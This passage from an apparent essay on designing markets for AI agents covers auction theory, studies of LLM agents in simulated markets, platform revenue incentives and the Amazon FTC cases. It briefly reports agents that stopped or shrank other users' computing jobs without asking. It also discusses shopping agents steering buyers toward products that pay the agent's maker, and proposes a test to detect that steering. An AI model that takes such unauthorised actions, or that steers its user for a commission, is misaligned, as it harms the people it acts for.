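For the simplest markets, there is a rule whose equilibrium matches the objective. In the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a lamp is worth 30 to a buyer and the best rival bid is 24. Any bid above 24 wins the lamp for 24, a gain of 6, while a bid of 22 misses that gain. If the best rival bid is 33, a bid of 35 wins the lamp for 33, a loss of 3. Bidding 30 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Economists call such an auction truthful. If all the agents bid their values, the lamp goes to whoever values it most, which maximises total surplus.

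The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends this to several items by charging each winner what the other bidders lose because that winner took part. If three people bid 50, 40 and 25 for two identical train seats, the first two win. Each of them keeps the third from getting a seat, so each pays 25.

In practice, truthful auctions are vulnerable to collusion, and bidders have to trust the auctioneer (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Google DeepMind, 2026). If the only rival for the lamp agrees to bid nothing, the buyer gets it for free. An operator that earns a percentage could also invent a second bid of 29, and the winner would have no way to check.

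### When both sides have something to hide

So far, only the buyers have had private information. A seller's agent has some too, because the operator doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept. For both sides to report honestly, neither side's price can depend on its own report. If the lamp is worth 30 to the buyer and 18 to the seller, the buyer would pay 18 and the seller would receive 30. The right trades happen, but the operator has to cover the 12 difference on this one.

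Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller can each lie and can each refuse to take part, no rule makes every worthwhile trade happen without money from outside. They assumed that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and independent, and that the ranges of possible values and costs overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a trade is worthwhile.

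The loss can be moderate. Suppose values and costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. The two agents each submit one price, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. In an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found in 1983, the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus 3.33, and the seller asks two-thirds of its cost plus 10. For the lamp, the bid is 23.33 and the ask is 22, so it sells for about 22.67. If the lamp were worth only 26 to the buyer, the bid would be 20.67 and the agents would miss a trade that would have created a surplus of 8. Trades happen only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 10. These trades produce 84% of the possible surplus, and in this example no rule that pays for itself can do better.

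An operator can't sensibly promise full efficiency in one-to-one haggling unless it plans to subsidise the trades. Where the goods are similar enough, bringing many buyers and sellers together works better, because an agent with close rivals has much less to gain from exaggerating.

### How much an equilibrium can lose

The price of anarchy is total welfare in the worst equilibrium as a percentage of the highest possible total. At 100%, selfish behaviour causes no loss of welfare. Trivedi and colleagues apply it to first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. These auctions are easy to run, and nobody has to trust the operator's report of a rival's bid. But agents bid below their values by different amounts. If one bidder values an item at 30 but expects weak competition and bids 16, another who values it at 20 can win with a bid of 17.

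In any equilibrium of a first-price auction for one item, welfare is at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%. To see why, suppose the bidder who values the item most values it at v, and the highest rival bid is p. This bidder could draw a bid b at random between 0 and 0.63v, with probability density 1/(v − b). Each bid above p wins and earns v − b, which cancels the density, so the expected gain is at least 0.63v − p. In equilibrium, the bidder must earn at least that much. The seller receives at least p, so the two together get at least 0.63v.

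Trivedi and colleagues improve this bound for markets where AI models bid to answer users' prompts. A model's value for a prompt is the expected reward for its answer minus the cost of producing it. If a second model's value is always at least half the average top value, competition keeps the winning bid at or above that half. The old bound applies to the rest, so the guarantee rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63, or about 82%. If the values are independent, an earlier result guarantees about 86%, and Trivedi and colleagues show that this result nearly holds when the values are nearly independent.

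They also simulated a market of 110 models and over 30,000 prompts. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare, compared with 78.1% for sending every prompt to the best single model. The number of serious competitors mattered more than the worst-case theory suggests. When one strong general model faced three weak or specialised ones, the auction lost up to 5.1% of welfare. Replacing one of the three with a second general model cut the loss to 0.8%. An operator can also enter its own model, which works like a reserve price (a minimum winning bid).

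The 99.2% figure covers only the bidders and the platform. Trivedi and colleagues assume that an answer is worth exactly what the user pays for it, so users gain nothing in any outcome. The bidders were algorithms that searched for an equilibrium, which language models don't always find.

### The choice of agent is a game too

Principals choose their agents before any bidding starts, and the best choice for one depends on what the others choose. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives an example in which two companies send agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second company can also buy a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell shows the first company's payoff, then the second's.

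| Second company's choice | First company: strong | First company: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong, tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap, tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

In every row, the first company does better with the cheap model, and in both columns, the second does best with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, a total of 7.80. If both used strong models without the tool, the total would be 8.14 and both would be better off, but each would have a reason to switch.

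If the operator bans the tool, both companies still choose cheap models, and the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. The tool adds only 0.24 to the value of the contract but costs 0.91. The second company buys it to shift the bargain in its own favour. This brings the company an extra 0.96, or 0.05 after the cost of the tool, while the first company loses 0.72.

The ban takes that 0.05 away, so the second company has a small reason to resist or get around the ban. The larger losses are in other negotiations. Suppose that in some contracts, price data prevents bad deals and adds 2 to the total. Each of those would lose about 1.09 under the ban, while each contract like the one in the table gains 0.67. If more than 38% of contracts were the kind that benefits from price data, the ban would do more harm than good. Madmon and Tennenholtz also warn that bans can discourage innovation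 and hurt the companies that make the tools. A charge of 0.10 for using the tool would make the second company drop it, while companies that gain much more from the tool would keep it.

They also tested restrictions using payoffs from real negotiations between 13 language models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models, except one outdated version, raised welfare by 11%. When the outdated version was also allowed, there was a second equilibrium in which both sides used it and welfare was lower than with no restriction. An operator that checks only one equilibrium could miss the worse outcome.

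### One agent for everyone or one each

An operator might respond to the trouble separate agents cause by having a single agent act for everybody. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares the two arrangements in 77 scenarios, using up to five models. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get fixes tested before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows results as a percentage of the best possible, when the separate agents could message one another.

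| | Opus 5: one for all | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one for all | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as separate agents did.

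Selfishness explains only part of this. On the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, but episodes where they did usually scored higher. In the meal and trip scenarios, agents nearly always passed the special request to the agent placing the order, but it often arrived after that agent had ordered.

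Small changes to the rules helped a lot. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, and Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without that block. For the computing budget, they added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the single agent. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions had the same effect.

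The single agent also received everyone's requests, and nobody had a reason to lie to it. It would lose these advantages in a market, where a buyer and a seller would be unwise to tell the same agent their limits unless they trusted whoever ran it. They would also exaggerate their needs if it served the most urgent first. A single agent therefore suits colleagues who share a budget better than strangers who bargain over money.

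### When every agent sends messages

In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (2026), Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas simulated customers looking for contractors as more of the customers got AI agents. Each customer had hidden preferences over six qualities, and a match formed if it was good enough for both sides. AI improved individual matches by inferring customers' preferences from free text. But once every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss, because agents no longer had to contact everyone to learn who wanted what.

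The problem is an externality, since each message takes up a contractor's time and the sender bears none of that burden. The size of the loss is less certain. If contractors had kept answering the same number of messages, five times the requests would have cut the response rate to about 10%. It fell to 2% instead, so they answered only 10 of every 500 messages, compared with 48 of every 100 before. The 88% figure therefore depends partly on how badly the simulated contractors coped with overload, and real contractors could filter their messages.

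A charge per message also gives richer principals more access. Equal message allowances would avoid this, provided the operator knows who is behind each account.

### What the agents should know about each other

Operators also set disclosure rules, often without much thought. More information seems likely to help, because agents can't make a good trade they don't know about. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models in three kinds of market. In their double auction, three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one item and submitted a single price at the same time. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest. In that order, each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, until a bid was lower than its paired ask and trading stopped.

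In one version, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew the exact values and costs. Knowing the exact figures cut the share of the possible surplus that agents achieved from 94.6% to 64.1% with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97.4% to 62.1% with Grok 4.7. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share fell only from 93.6% to 92.0%.

The agents still paired up almost correctly, but they asked for too much. A buyer's agent that knows the seller would accept 18 is tempted to bid 19, and a seller's agent that knows the buyer would pay 30 is tempted to ask 29. If both try for the better deal, the bid is below the ask and the lamp stays unsold. The single round makes this worse because neither agent can revise its offer.

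Exact figures were more useful in complicated trades. When two agents bartered over ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. A mediator that received exact values and proposed a trade came close to the best total. If principals trust the operator with their limits, it can therefore often get the benefit of detailed information without showing that information to the other side.

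Correct information can also lead every agent to choose the same option. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, agents sent jobs to two servers. At one point nine jobs remained, and the servers could handle six and two. When the agents learned that the larger server was working again, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it, so three jobs failed while the smaller server sat idle. This wasn't an equilibrium, because any one of the nine could have raised its chance of success from two-thirds to certainty by switching. In equilibrium, seven agents would choose the larger server and two the smaller, and eight jobs would succeed. The rules were good, so the loss came from the agents' choices. With two other models, giving each agent a different number without saying how to use it spread the jobs out better.

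### Learning tax rules in simulation

If theory can't predict how agents will respond to a rule, the designer can simulate agents that learn under it and observe what they do. The best-known early attempt is a Salesforce tax project, described in *The AI Economist* (2020) and in a fuller version of the same title by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021). In the simulation, agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, and some earned more per house than others. A planner set income tax rates for each of ten tax years and shared the revenue equally among the agents.

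The agents learned to maximise their own utility under the current taxes, while the planner learned which taxes led to the best results once agents had adapted. This is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents on random taxes before letting the planner optimise.

One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity. Equality runs from 0, when one agent has all the money, to 1, when all have the same, and productivity is total income. In the 2020 version, the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes, so the product rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Like the Nash objective, this product rewards balance, but it measures only money, not how hard agents work for it.

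The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For each income level, it sets the tax on an extra dollar at:

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight society puts on extra money for people above that income, a is larger where high incomes thin out faster, and e is how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, the rate is 31% when e is 0.87 and 12% when e is 3.

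In a simple economy that fitted the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the building economy, it scored higher than the formula on equality times productivity, by 16% in the 2020 version and, in the 2021 version, by 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. The formula assumes that people respond to taxes independently, but here a tax on the best builder also hurt the gatherers who sold it wood. A standard estimate put e at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3, which Zheng and colleagues used in their comparison.

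The agents also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. The planner's highest rates fell on middle incomes, with lower rates on either side. If the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 and 10% on everything else, an agent that earns 160 every year pays 128 over two years. If it earns 40 one year and 280 the next, it pays only 80. Alternating between low and high incomes never saves money under a schedule where rates only rise with income, and Zheng and colleagues saw none of it under a version of the US schedule. The planner beat the formula despite the avoidance, because it had trained against agents that did this.

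It had not trained against anything the simulation left out, such as moving abroad or splitting income among false identities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare function. In the 2021 version, the Saez taxes always beat the US schedule on a utilitarian objective but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

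Later projects replaced the trained agents with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play 100 workers with jobs, opinions and earning power based on US census data. Another copy of the model proposed taxes that raised the study's welfare measure by 93% compared with the US schedule. The abstract describes an improvement on Saez's solution, but in the results a tuned version of the Saez approach raised welfare more, by 114%. In a small run where three workers elected the planner, two of them kept choosing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. *TaxAgent* (2025), another planner built on a language model, increased equality without a large loss of productivity.

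In *Economic World Model* (2026), language models tested candidate taxes in a simulated economy before choosing one. The economy's output was about 9% higher than when they chose without testing, and 10% higher after a simulated shock. This is evidence that testing rules first helps, though output is only a proxy for welfare. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulate marketplaces to test whether the agents themselves keep a market stable and honest.

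### Picking a rule by simulated equilibrium

An operator can use the same approach for its own rules. It starts with a few candidates, such as two auction formats or two disclosure policies, and simulated principals whose true preferences it knows. Under each rule, it lets the agents adapt until none can gain much by changing only its own strategy, then scores the outcome by the principals' true utilities. It should repeat this from different starting points, because the same rule can have good and bad equilibria. Trivedi and colleagues solved each of their markets twice, the second time steering the bidders towards the worst outcome that was still nearly an equilibrium. The simulated agents also need the options real ones will have, including opening second accounts, colluding and leaving for a rival market.

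The answer can still depend on which models play the agents. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, pairs of agents bartered two kinds of goods. Each agent knew either how its partner ranked the goods or exactly how much its partner valued each one.

| Share of possible gains | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
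| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

An operator that simulated its market with GPT-6 Sol would choose to disclose only rankings, while one that used Claude Sonnet 5 would choose to disclose exact values. If every pair of traders in the real market were either two GPT-6 Sol agents or two Claude Sonnet 5 agents, rankings would be better when more than about two-thirds of the pairs were GPT-6 Sol. Mixed pairs could change that figure, so the operator should simulate them too. If it doesn't know which models its users will bring, it could choose the rule with the better worst result. In this case it would disclose exact values, whose worst result is 79.0%, compared with 68.9% for rankings.

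The mix of agents can also change faster than the rules, as it did on Forter's network after Meta's Muse arrived. An operator should therefore save its simulation and rerun it whenever a new model takes a large share of its trades.

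## Checking the operator's revenue against participants' welfare

An operator can simulate its candidate rules, find the one that serves its principals best, and then choose another because it brings in more money. Operators earn money from fees, advertising and subscriptions, none of which exactly tracks principals' welfare. Anyone judging a market therefore has to work out which outcomes raise the operator's revenue, whatever objective it has published.

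### Reading the objective from decisions

It is easiest to start with the operator's fees. An operator that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices rise, as long as buyers keep buying. An operator that sells advertising earns more when buyers struggle to find good products further down the page, because sellers then pay more for places near the top. The ranking formula shows how far the operator acts on this incentive. An outsider can test it by listing two identical lamps, advertising only one and seeing how much higher it appears.

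Internal experiments reveal more, because large platforms test many changes on a sample of users before launching them. Their usefulness depends on which results can stop a launch. If a manager's bonus depends on advertising revenue and nobody's depends on returned goods, a change that increases both revenue and returns will probably go ahead.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023. *Amazon designed its algorithm at Jeff Bezos’s urging* (Ivanova, 2023) reports that the FTC alleges Bezos, then chief executive, told executives to "accept more defects" in search results, meaning ads with little relevance to the search, because ads earned more than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. On the FTC's account, Amazon counted harm to shoppers only when it made them spend less. Amazon replied that the FTC had taken the material out of context.

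With enough such decisions, an analyst can use revealed preference to estimate how much weight the operator gives buyers' losses. Suppose it launches a page layout that earns it $10 and costs buyers $25, and rejects another that would earn it $4 and cost buyers $20. If it gives each dollar of buyers' losses a fixed weight relative to a dollar of its own revenue, the launch implies a weight below 10/25 = 0.4 and the rejection implies a weight above 4/20 = 0.2. An operator that claims to put its users first should have a weight above 1. The method needs records of both launched and rejected changes, and an estimate of buyers' losses that doesn't come from the operator's sales.

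### The most profitable auction

Revenue and welfare conflict even in a second-price auction, where honest bidding is each agent's best strategy. Suppose two agents bid for the top place in the operator's results. Each agent's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other's, and an unsold place is worth nothing to the operator. The higher value averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3. The winner pays the lower value, so revenue averages 1/3 and the winner's gain averages 1/3.

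Now the operator adds a reserve price of 1/2. If only one bidder bids above it, that bidder wins and pays 1/2. Honest bidding is still best, because the reserve doesn't depend on anyone's bid. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, calculate the revenue from three cases, and the bidders' surplus can be calculated from the same cases.

| Values | Probability | Revenue: no reserve → reserve | Bidders' surplus: no reserve → reserve |
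|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 → 0 | 1/6 → 0 |
| One above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/4 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 → 2/3 | 1/6 → 1/6 |
| Average | | 1/3 → 5/12 | 1/3 → 1/6 |

Revenue rises by a quarter and bidders' surplus halves. Total surplus falls from 2/3 to 7/12 because the place goes unsold a quarter of the time, although both agents could have used it. Most of the bidders' loss comes from cases where only one value is above 1/2, when the winner pays twice as much on average for the same place.

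For any reserve R between 0 and 1, revenue is (1 + 3R² − 4R³)/3, which is highest at R = 1/2, where it equals 5/12. Total surplus is 2(1 − R³)/3, which is highest with no reserve. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no other auction would earn the operator more than 5/12 here. When bidders' values come independently from the same well-behaved distribution, the revenue-maximizing reserve is the price the operator would charge a lone buyer, however many bidders there are (Roughgarden, 2016, *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*).

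When bidders differ, the most profitable auction can even pick the wrong winner. Myerson's rule gives each bidder a score:

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

Here v is the bidder's value, F(v) is the probability that a bidder of this kind values the item at v or less, and f(v) is the probability density at v. The second term corrects for the discount that selling at v would give to bidders with higher values. The item goes to the bidder with the highest score, if that score is above zero. The score is 2v − 1 for a bidder whose value lies between 0 and 1, and 2v − 2 for one whose value lies between 0 and 2. A bidder of the first kind with a value of 0.8 scores 0.6 and beats a bidder of the second kind with a value of 1.2, who scores 0.4. An operator with a long record of each principal's bids could handicap those who usually pay most.

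Lowering the reserve from 0.5 to 0.4, though, cuts the operator's revenue by only about 2% and raises the bidders' surplus by about 30%. Near the most profitable reserve, a small change hardly affects revenue but still moves a good deal of money between the operator and the bidders.

Yahoo tested new reserve prices for its search advertising in 2008. It had previously required at least 10 cents a click for every search term. Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz estimated the most profitable reserve for about half a million terms, and for many it was 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo cautiously set its new reserves halfway between the old ones and the estimates. Roughgarden reports that revenue rose by several percent and that the new reserves worked especially well for valuable terms with fewer than six bidders. The result did not include advertisers' losses, but in the theory a higher reserve raises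 revenue only by making winners pay more.

### When serving users pays

A third bidder is worth more to the operator than the reserve. With three bidders and no reserve, revenue averages 1/2 and total surplus 3/4. This follows a theorem by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer that one extra bidder brings in at least as much revenue as the best possible reserve. The operator also has less reason to set a reserve when there are more bidders, since a reserve of 1/2 raises revenue by 25% with two bidders but only 6% with three. But the first two bidders do no better with a third bidder than with the reserve, as each expects a surplus of 1/12 either way. Existing customers may therefore not share the operator's interest in growth, even when growth benefits the market as a whole.

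The need for repeat business also restrains the operator. Suppose that without a reserve price, there is a 5% chance after each auction that the two bidders leave for good, so the operator can expect 20 auctions. The reserve price raises revenue per auction by a quarter, so it increases total revenue only if the operator can still expect more than 16 auctions, which requires the chance of leaving to stay below 6.25%. If agents can switch to a rival market in seconds, the reserve price could easily push the chance above that level.

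In a young market, network effects give the operator a strong reason to please both buyers and sellers, because each buyer who leaves makes the market less useful to sellers, and each seller who then leaves drives away more buyers. Once everyone has joined, network effects protect the operator, because nobody wants to leave alone. An operator's good record from the market's early years is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat participants later.

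Operators can also use their ranking to push prices down. In *Platform design when sellers use pricing algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that reward sellers who cut prices by showing them to more buyers. In theory, such rules can help buyers greatly even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations with algorithms that learned prices by trial and error, buyers and the platform could both gain, but this sometimes required rules that took past prices into account and treated sellers unequally. These rules stopped the algorithms from taking turns winning customers and splitting the profits. An operator that promised to treat all sellers alike would give up some of this benefit.

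Whether the operator gains too depends on how it earns its money, as the same economists found in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2020), an earlier version of the paper. Suppose steering lowers the price of a lamp from $30 to $24 and raises the number of buyers from 10 to 11. An operator that charges $3 per sale earns $33 instead of $30. One that takes 20% of the price earns $52.80 instead of $60, and would need 13 buyers to earn more than before. This kind of steering is therefore more attractive to an operator that charges a flat fee per sale than to one that takes a percentage.

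### Steering by price in the Amazon case

Amazon steers buyers by price too. When several sellers offer the same product, it features one offer in a prominent position called the Buy Box. Amazon argues that it simply declines to promote offers that aren't competitively priced, and that an FTC victory would force it to feature higher prices. It adds that shoppers still buy over 80% of retail goods in physical stores and can easily compare.

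According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified sellers' offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price elsewhere, and that until 2019 its contracts also expressly banned discounts outside Amazon. The FTC, 18 states and Puerto Rico put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year.

A rule against high prices could raise them. For example, a lamp costs its seller $18. The dominant marketplace charges fees of $9 and a small rival charges $3, so the seller asks $30 on the dominant marketplace and $24 on the rival. If the dominant marketplace removes the $30 offer from its featured position, the seller can cut that price to $24 and lose $3 on every lamp, or raise the price on the rival to $30. Raising it is the better choice if most customers are on the dominant marketplace. Buyers on the rival now pay $6 more, and its lower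 fees no longer attract them.

Johnson and colleagues' rules reward a seller for cutting its price on the platform, whereas the alleged rule punishes a seller for charging less elsewhere. The dominant marketplace could feature only competitive offers and still be keeping prices up, so the evidence that matters is what happened to prices in other stores.

No court has yet decided whether that happened. Judge John Chun let the case proceed in 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). Both sides answered each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, and replies are due on 23 December. Chun is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, but the trial may be delayed because Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether delays in a similar California case should push it back (Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

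### A reserve that depends on the bid

On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, this time over its advertising auctions. They allege that Amazon told advertisers the winner would pay just enough to beat the runner-up, but from 2019 added hidden surcharges that came to over $20 billion (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales*, 2026). TechSpot reports that the surcharges allegedly affected 70% to 80% of auctions.

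In its defence, Amazon explains how its two reserve prices work. The "hard" reserve is the least an advertiser must bid to enter. The "soft" reserve is Amazon's estimate of what the ad's position is worth. A winner who bids more than the soft reserve pays the soft reserve, and a winner who bids less pays the full bid.

Suppose a click is worth $2 to an advertiser, which bids $2 but needs only $1.21 to beat the runner-up. In an ordinary second-price auction, it pays $1.21 and gains 79 cents. With a soft reserve of $1.80, it pays $1.80. With a soft reserve of $2.50, it still wins but pays its full $2 bid and gains nothing, though a bid of $1.21 would have won the same position for 79 cents less. Honest bidding is safe under the reserve in Myerson's auction because a bid below that reserve loses. A soft reserve above the bid turns the sale into a first-price auction, so an advertiser that believes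 it is in a second-price auction will bid too much.

Amazon replies that advertisers adjust their bids to the results they see, not to descriptions of the auction. It also points out that nobody pays more than their bid, and that the average winning bid halved between 2019 and 2024 while the average cost per click stayed flat after inflation. It credits the lower bids to a ranking that favours relevant ads, and says that individual advertisers' conversion rates rose by 24% from 2021 to 2025.

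These figures support the defence less than they seem to. If bids halved and prices didn't fall, winners were paying about twice as large a share of their bids as before, as one would expect if the auction had become closer to first-price. The FTC and the states also quote internal documents warning that disclosure would start a "downward spiral" of lower bids (Maryland Attorney General's *Maryland, FTC Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme* (2026)). If the quotations are accurate, some people at Amazon thought that descriptions did affect bids. The relevance argument is stronger for shoppers. A ranking can show them better ads while the pricing rule takes more from advertisers, and an operator that reports only the improvement in ads leaves out the effect on advertisers, who are also its principals.

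The size of the surcharges is still only alleged. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* describes a newer allegation that Amazon secretly raised some advertising prices by as much as 250% to add $87 million to its revenue.

### What Uber's drivers earned

Researchers at Oxford and the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange compared Uber drivers' pay before and after a change in the platform's pricing, using more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. Manchon (2026) summarises the results in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*. After Uber introduced a dynamic pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, but drivers' inflation-adjusted hourly earnings before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%.

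Uber said it didn't recognise the figures. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of other changes in 2023, and 258 drivers is a small sample. But the data cover both what passengers paid and what drivers received, and neither group could see both amounts. An operator that sets the two prices separately can widen the gap between them without either side noticing, and its agents could do the same in a negotiation.

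### Who pays for a shopping agent

The maker of a shopping agent faces the same conflict as a marketplace, because it decides what the buyer sees. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid a small fee on each completed purchase and shoppers paid nothing extra. OpenAI said the fee would not influence which products it showed. In early 2026, it began testing ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. Around the same time, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude and rely on subscriptions and business customers.

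Suppose an agent can recommend either of two lamps. The first is worth $30 to the buyer and costs $25, and its seller pays the agent's maker 2%, or 50 cents. The second is worth $28 and costs $26, but its seller pays 10%, or $2.60. Recommending the second earns the maker an extra $2.10 and leaves the buyer $3 worse off. If every seller paid 4%, the maker would earn $1 on the first lamp and $1.04 on the second, and would have almost no reason to steer buyers to the second. Charging buyers a subscription instead removes even that reason. But it gives the maker only a weak reason to choose well, because buyers, like the participants in Project Deal, find it hard to tell a good agent from a mediocre one.

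There is a reasonable case for paid placement. *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026) includes remarks by Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. He observes that many internet companies earn money by directing demand to sellers, and that a seller's willingness to pay for attention can itself be a useful signal to buyers. A seller whose lamp satisfies most people who see it can afford to pay more per view than a seller whose lamp disappoints them. Amazon gives the example of portable chargers, which advertising brought to people searching for cables before the chargers had enough reviews to rank well. The signal works less well when a seller can pay more only because its margin is higher. Collison expects personal agents to reward better products because he assumes they will be on the consumer's side.

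In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label made AI agents slightly less likely to choose a product. This offers some reassurance, but those agents worked for a hypothetical shopper, and the label showed that the seller had paid the shop. If the seller instead pays the agent's own maker, the agent may have instructions to favour the sponsor, or training that has the same effect.

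A tester could check for this by repeating one request many times and randomly swapping the commissions on the two lamps. An agent that ignores commissions would choose the lamp with the higher commission about half the time, even if it strongly prefers one lamp. Over 400 requests, chance would rarely move that share by more than 5 percentage points, so 60% would be strong evidence of steering. The test costs little to run, but the maker has to let someone else set the commissions.

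### What outsiders can verify

Remedies for these conflicts differ in how much they require outsiders to take on trust.

| Remedy | What outsiders can verify | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the agent from the marketplace | Who owns the agent and who pays its maker | Whether it chooses well |
| Tying fees to outcomes | Returns, complaints and refunded fees | Losses that buyers never notice |
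| Publishing the ranking objective | What the operator has promised | Whether the ranking follows the promise |
| Outside audit | Whether recorded prices and rankings fit the stated rule | Discussions that nobody recorded |
| User ownership | Who receives the profit | Whether managers serve the members |

Separation works only if the marketplace lets outside agents in. Manchon describes Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser shops on Amazon for its users. A federal judge blocked Comet, but in August 2026 an appeals court vacated that order, reasoning that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. The case continues. An independent agent can compare prices across stores, which a marketplace's own agent has little reason to do, but it can still take commissions from sellers.

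Whether refunding the fee on returned products is a strong enough incentive depends on how much more the maker could earn from another product. In the two-lamp example, the maker earns 50 cents on the first lamp if nobody returns it. The second lamp would pay more unless over four in five buyers returned it. For the incentive to work at lower return rates, the maker would have to pay a penalty larger than its commission, and it would then gain from making returns difficult.

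A published objective gives regulators something to enforce, and the advertising suit rests on the difference between Amazon's description of its auction and its alleged practice. Amazon says that it now discloses its use of reserve prices and regularly audits how its staff describe the auction. But the description "relevance and bid" fits almost any weighting of the two, and the states allege that advertisers couldn't discover the surcharges because Amazon limited the data they received. In a first-price auction, the kind that Trivedi and colleagues studied, winners pay what they bid, so advertisers could check their prices without that data. An operator that values trust over theoretical elegance might reasonably choose a first-price auction for this reason alone.

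Outside testers can find price differences that no single user could. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers shop for the same groceries through Instacart, and at one Safeway the same dozen eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart called its price tests limited and random, and ended them within two weeks of the report. Agents could repeat the volunteers' comparison every day for very little money, provided the operator can't recognise the testers.

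Explaining the differences requires access to the operator's internal records, and getting it is slow when the operator resists. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* records months of argument over self-deleting messages and legal privilege. Amazon denies using either to hide evidence. In July 2026 a judge ordered it to hand over several documents it had withheld. An auditor with a complete log of bids, ranking scores and prices could instead recalculate a sample of auctions under the published rule, and would find a soft reserve in an afternoon without reading anyone's messages. The operator has to keep that log from the start and give the auditor a way to detect deletions.

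User ownership changes the operator's objective. If the two bidders in Myerson's auction owned the operator and shared its revenue, they would reject the reserve price, because together they would receive 7/12 with it and 2/3 without it. Their payout must not depend on the auction they are bidding in, or the losing bidder would gain by pushing up the price. It also matters which users own the operator, because a marketplace owned only by its sellers would have as much reason as any other operator to keep prices high for buyers.

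## Why a shared metric fails when many agents optimise against it

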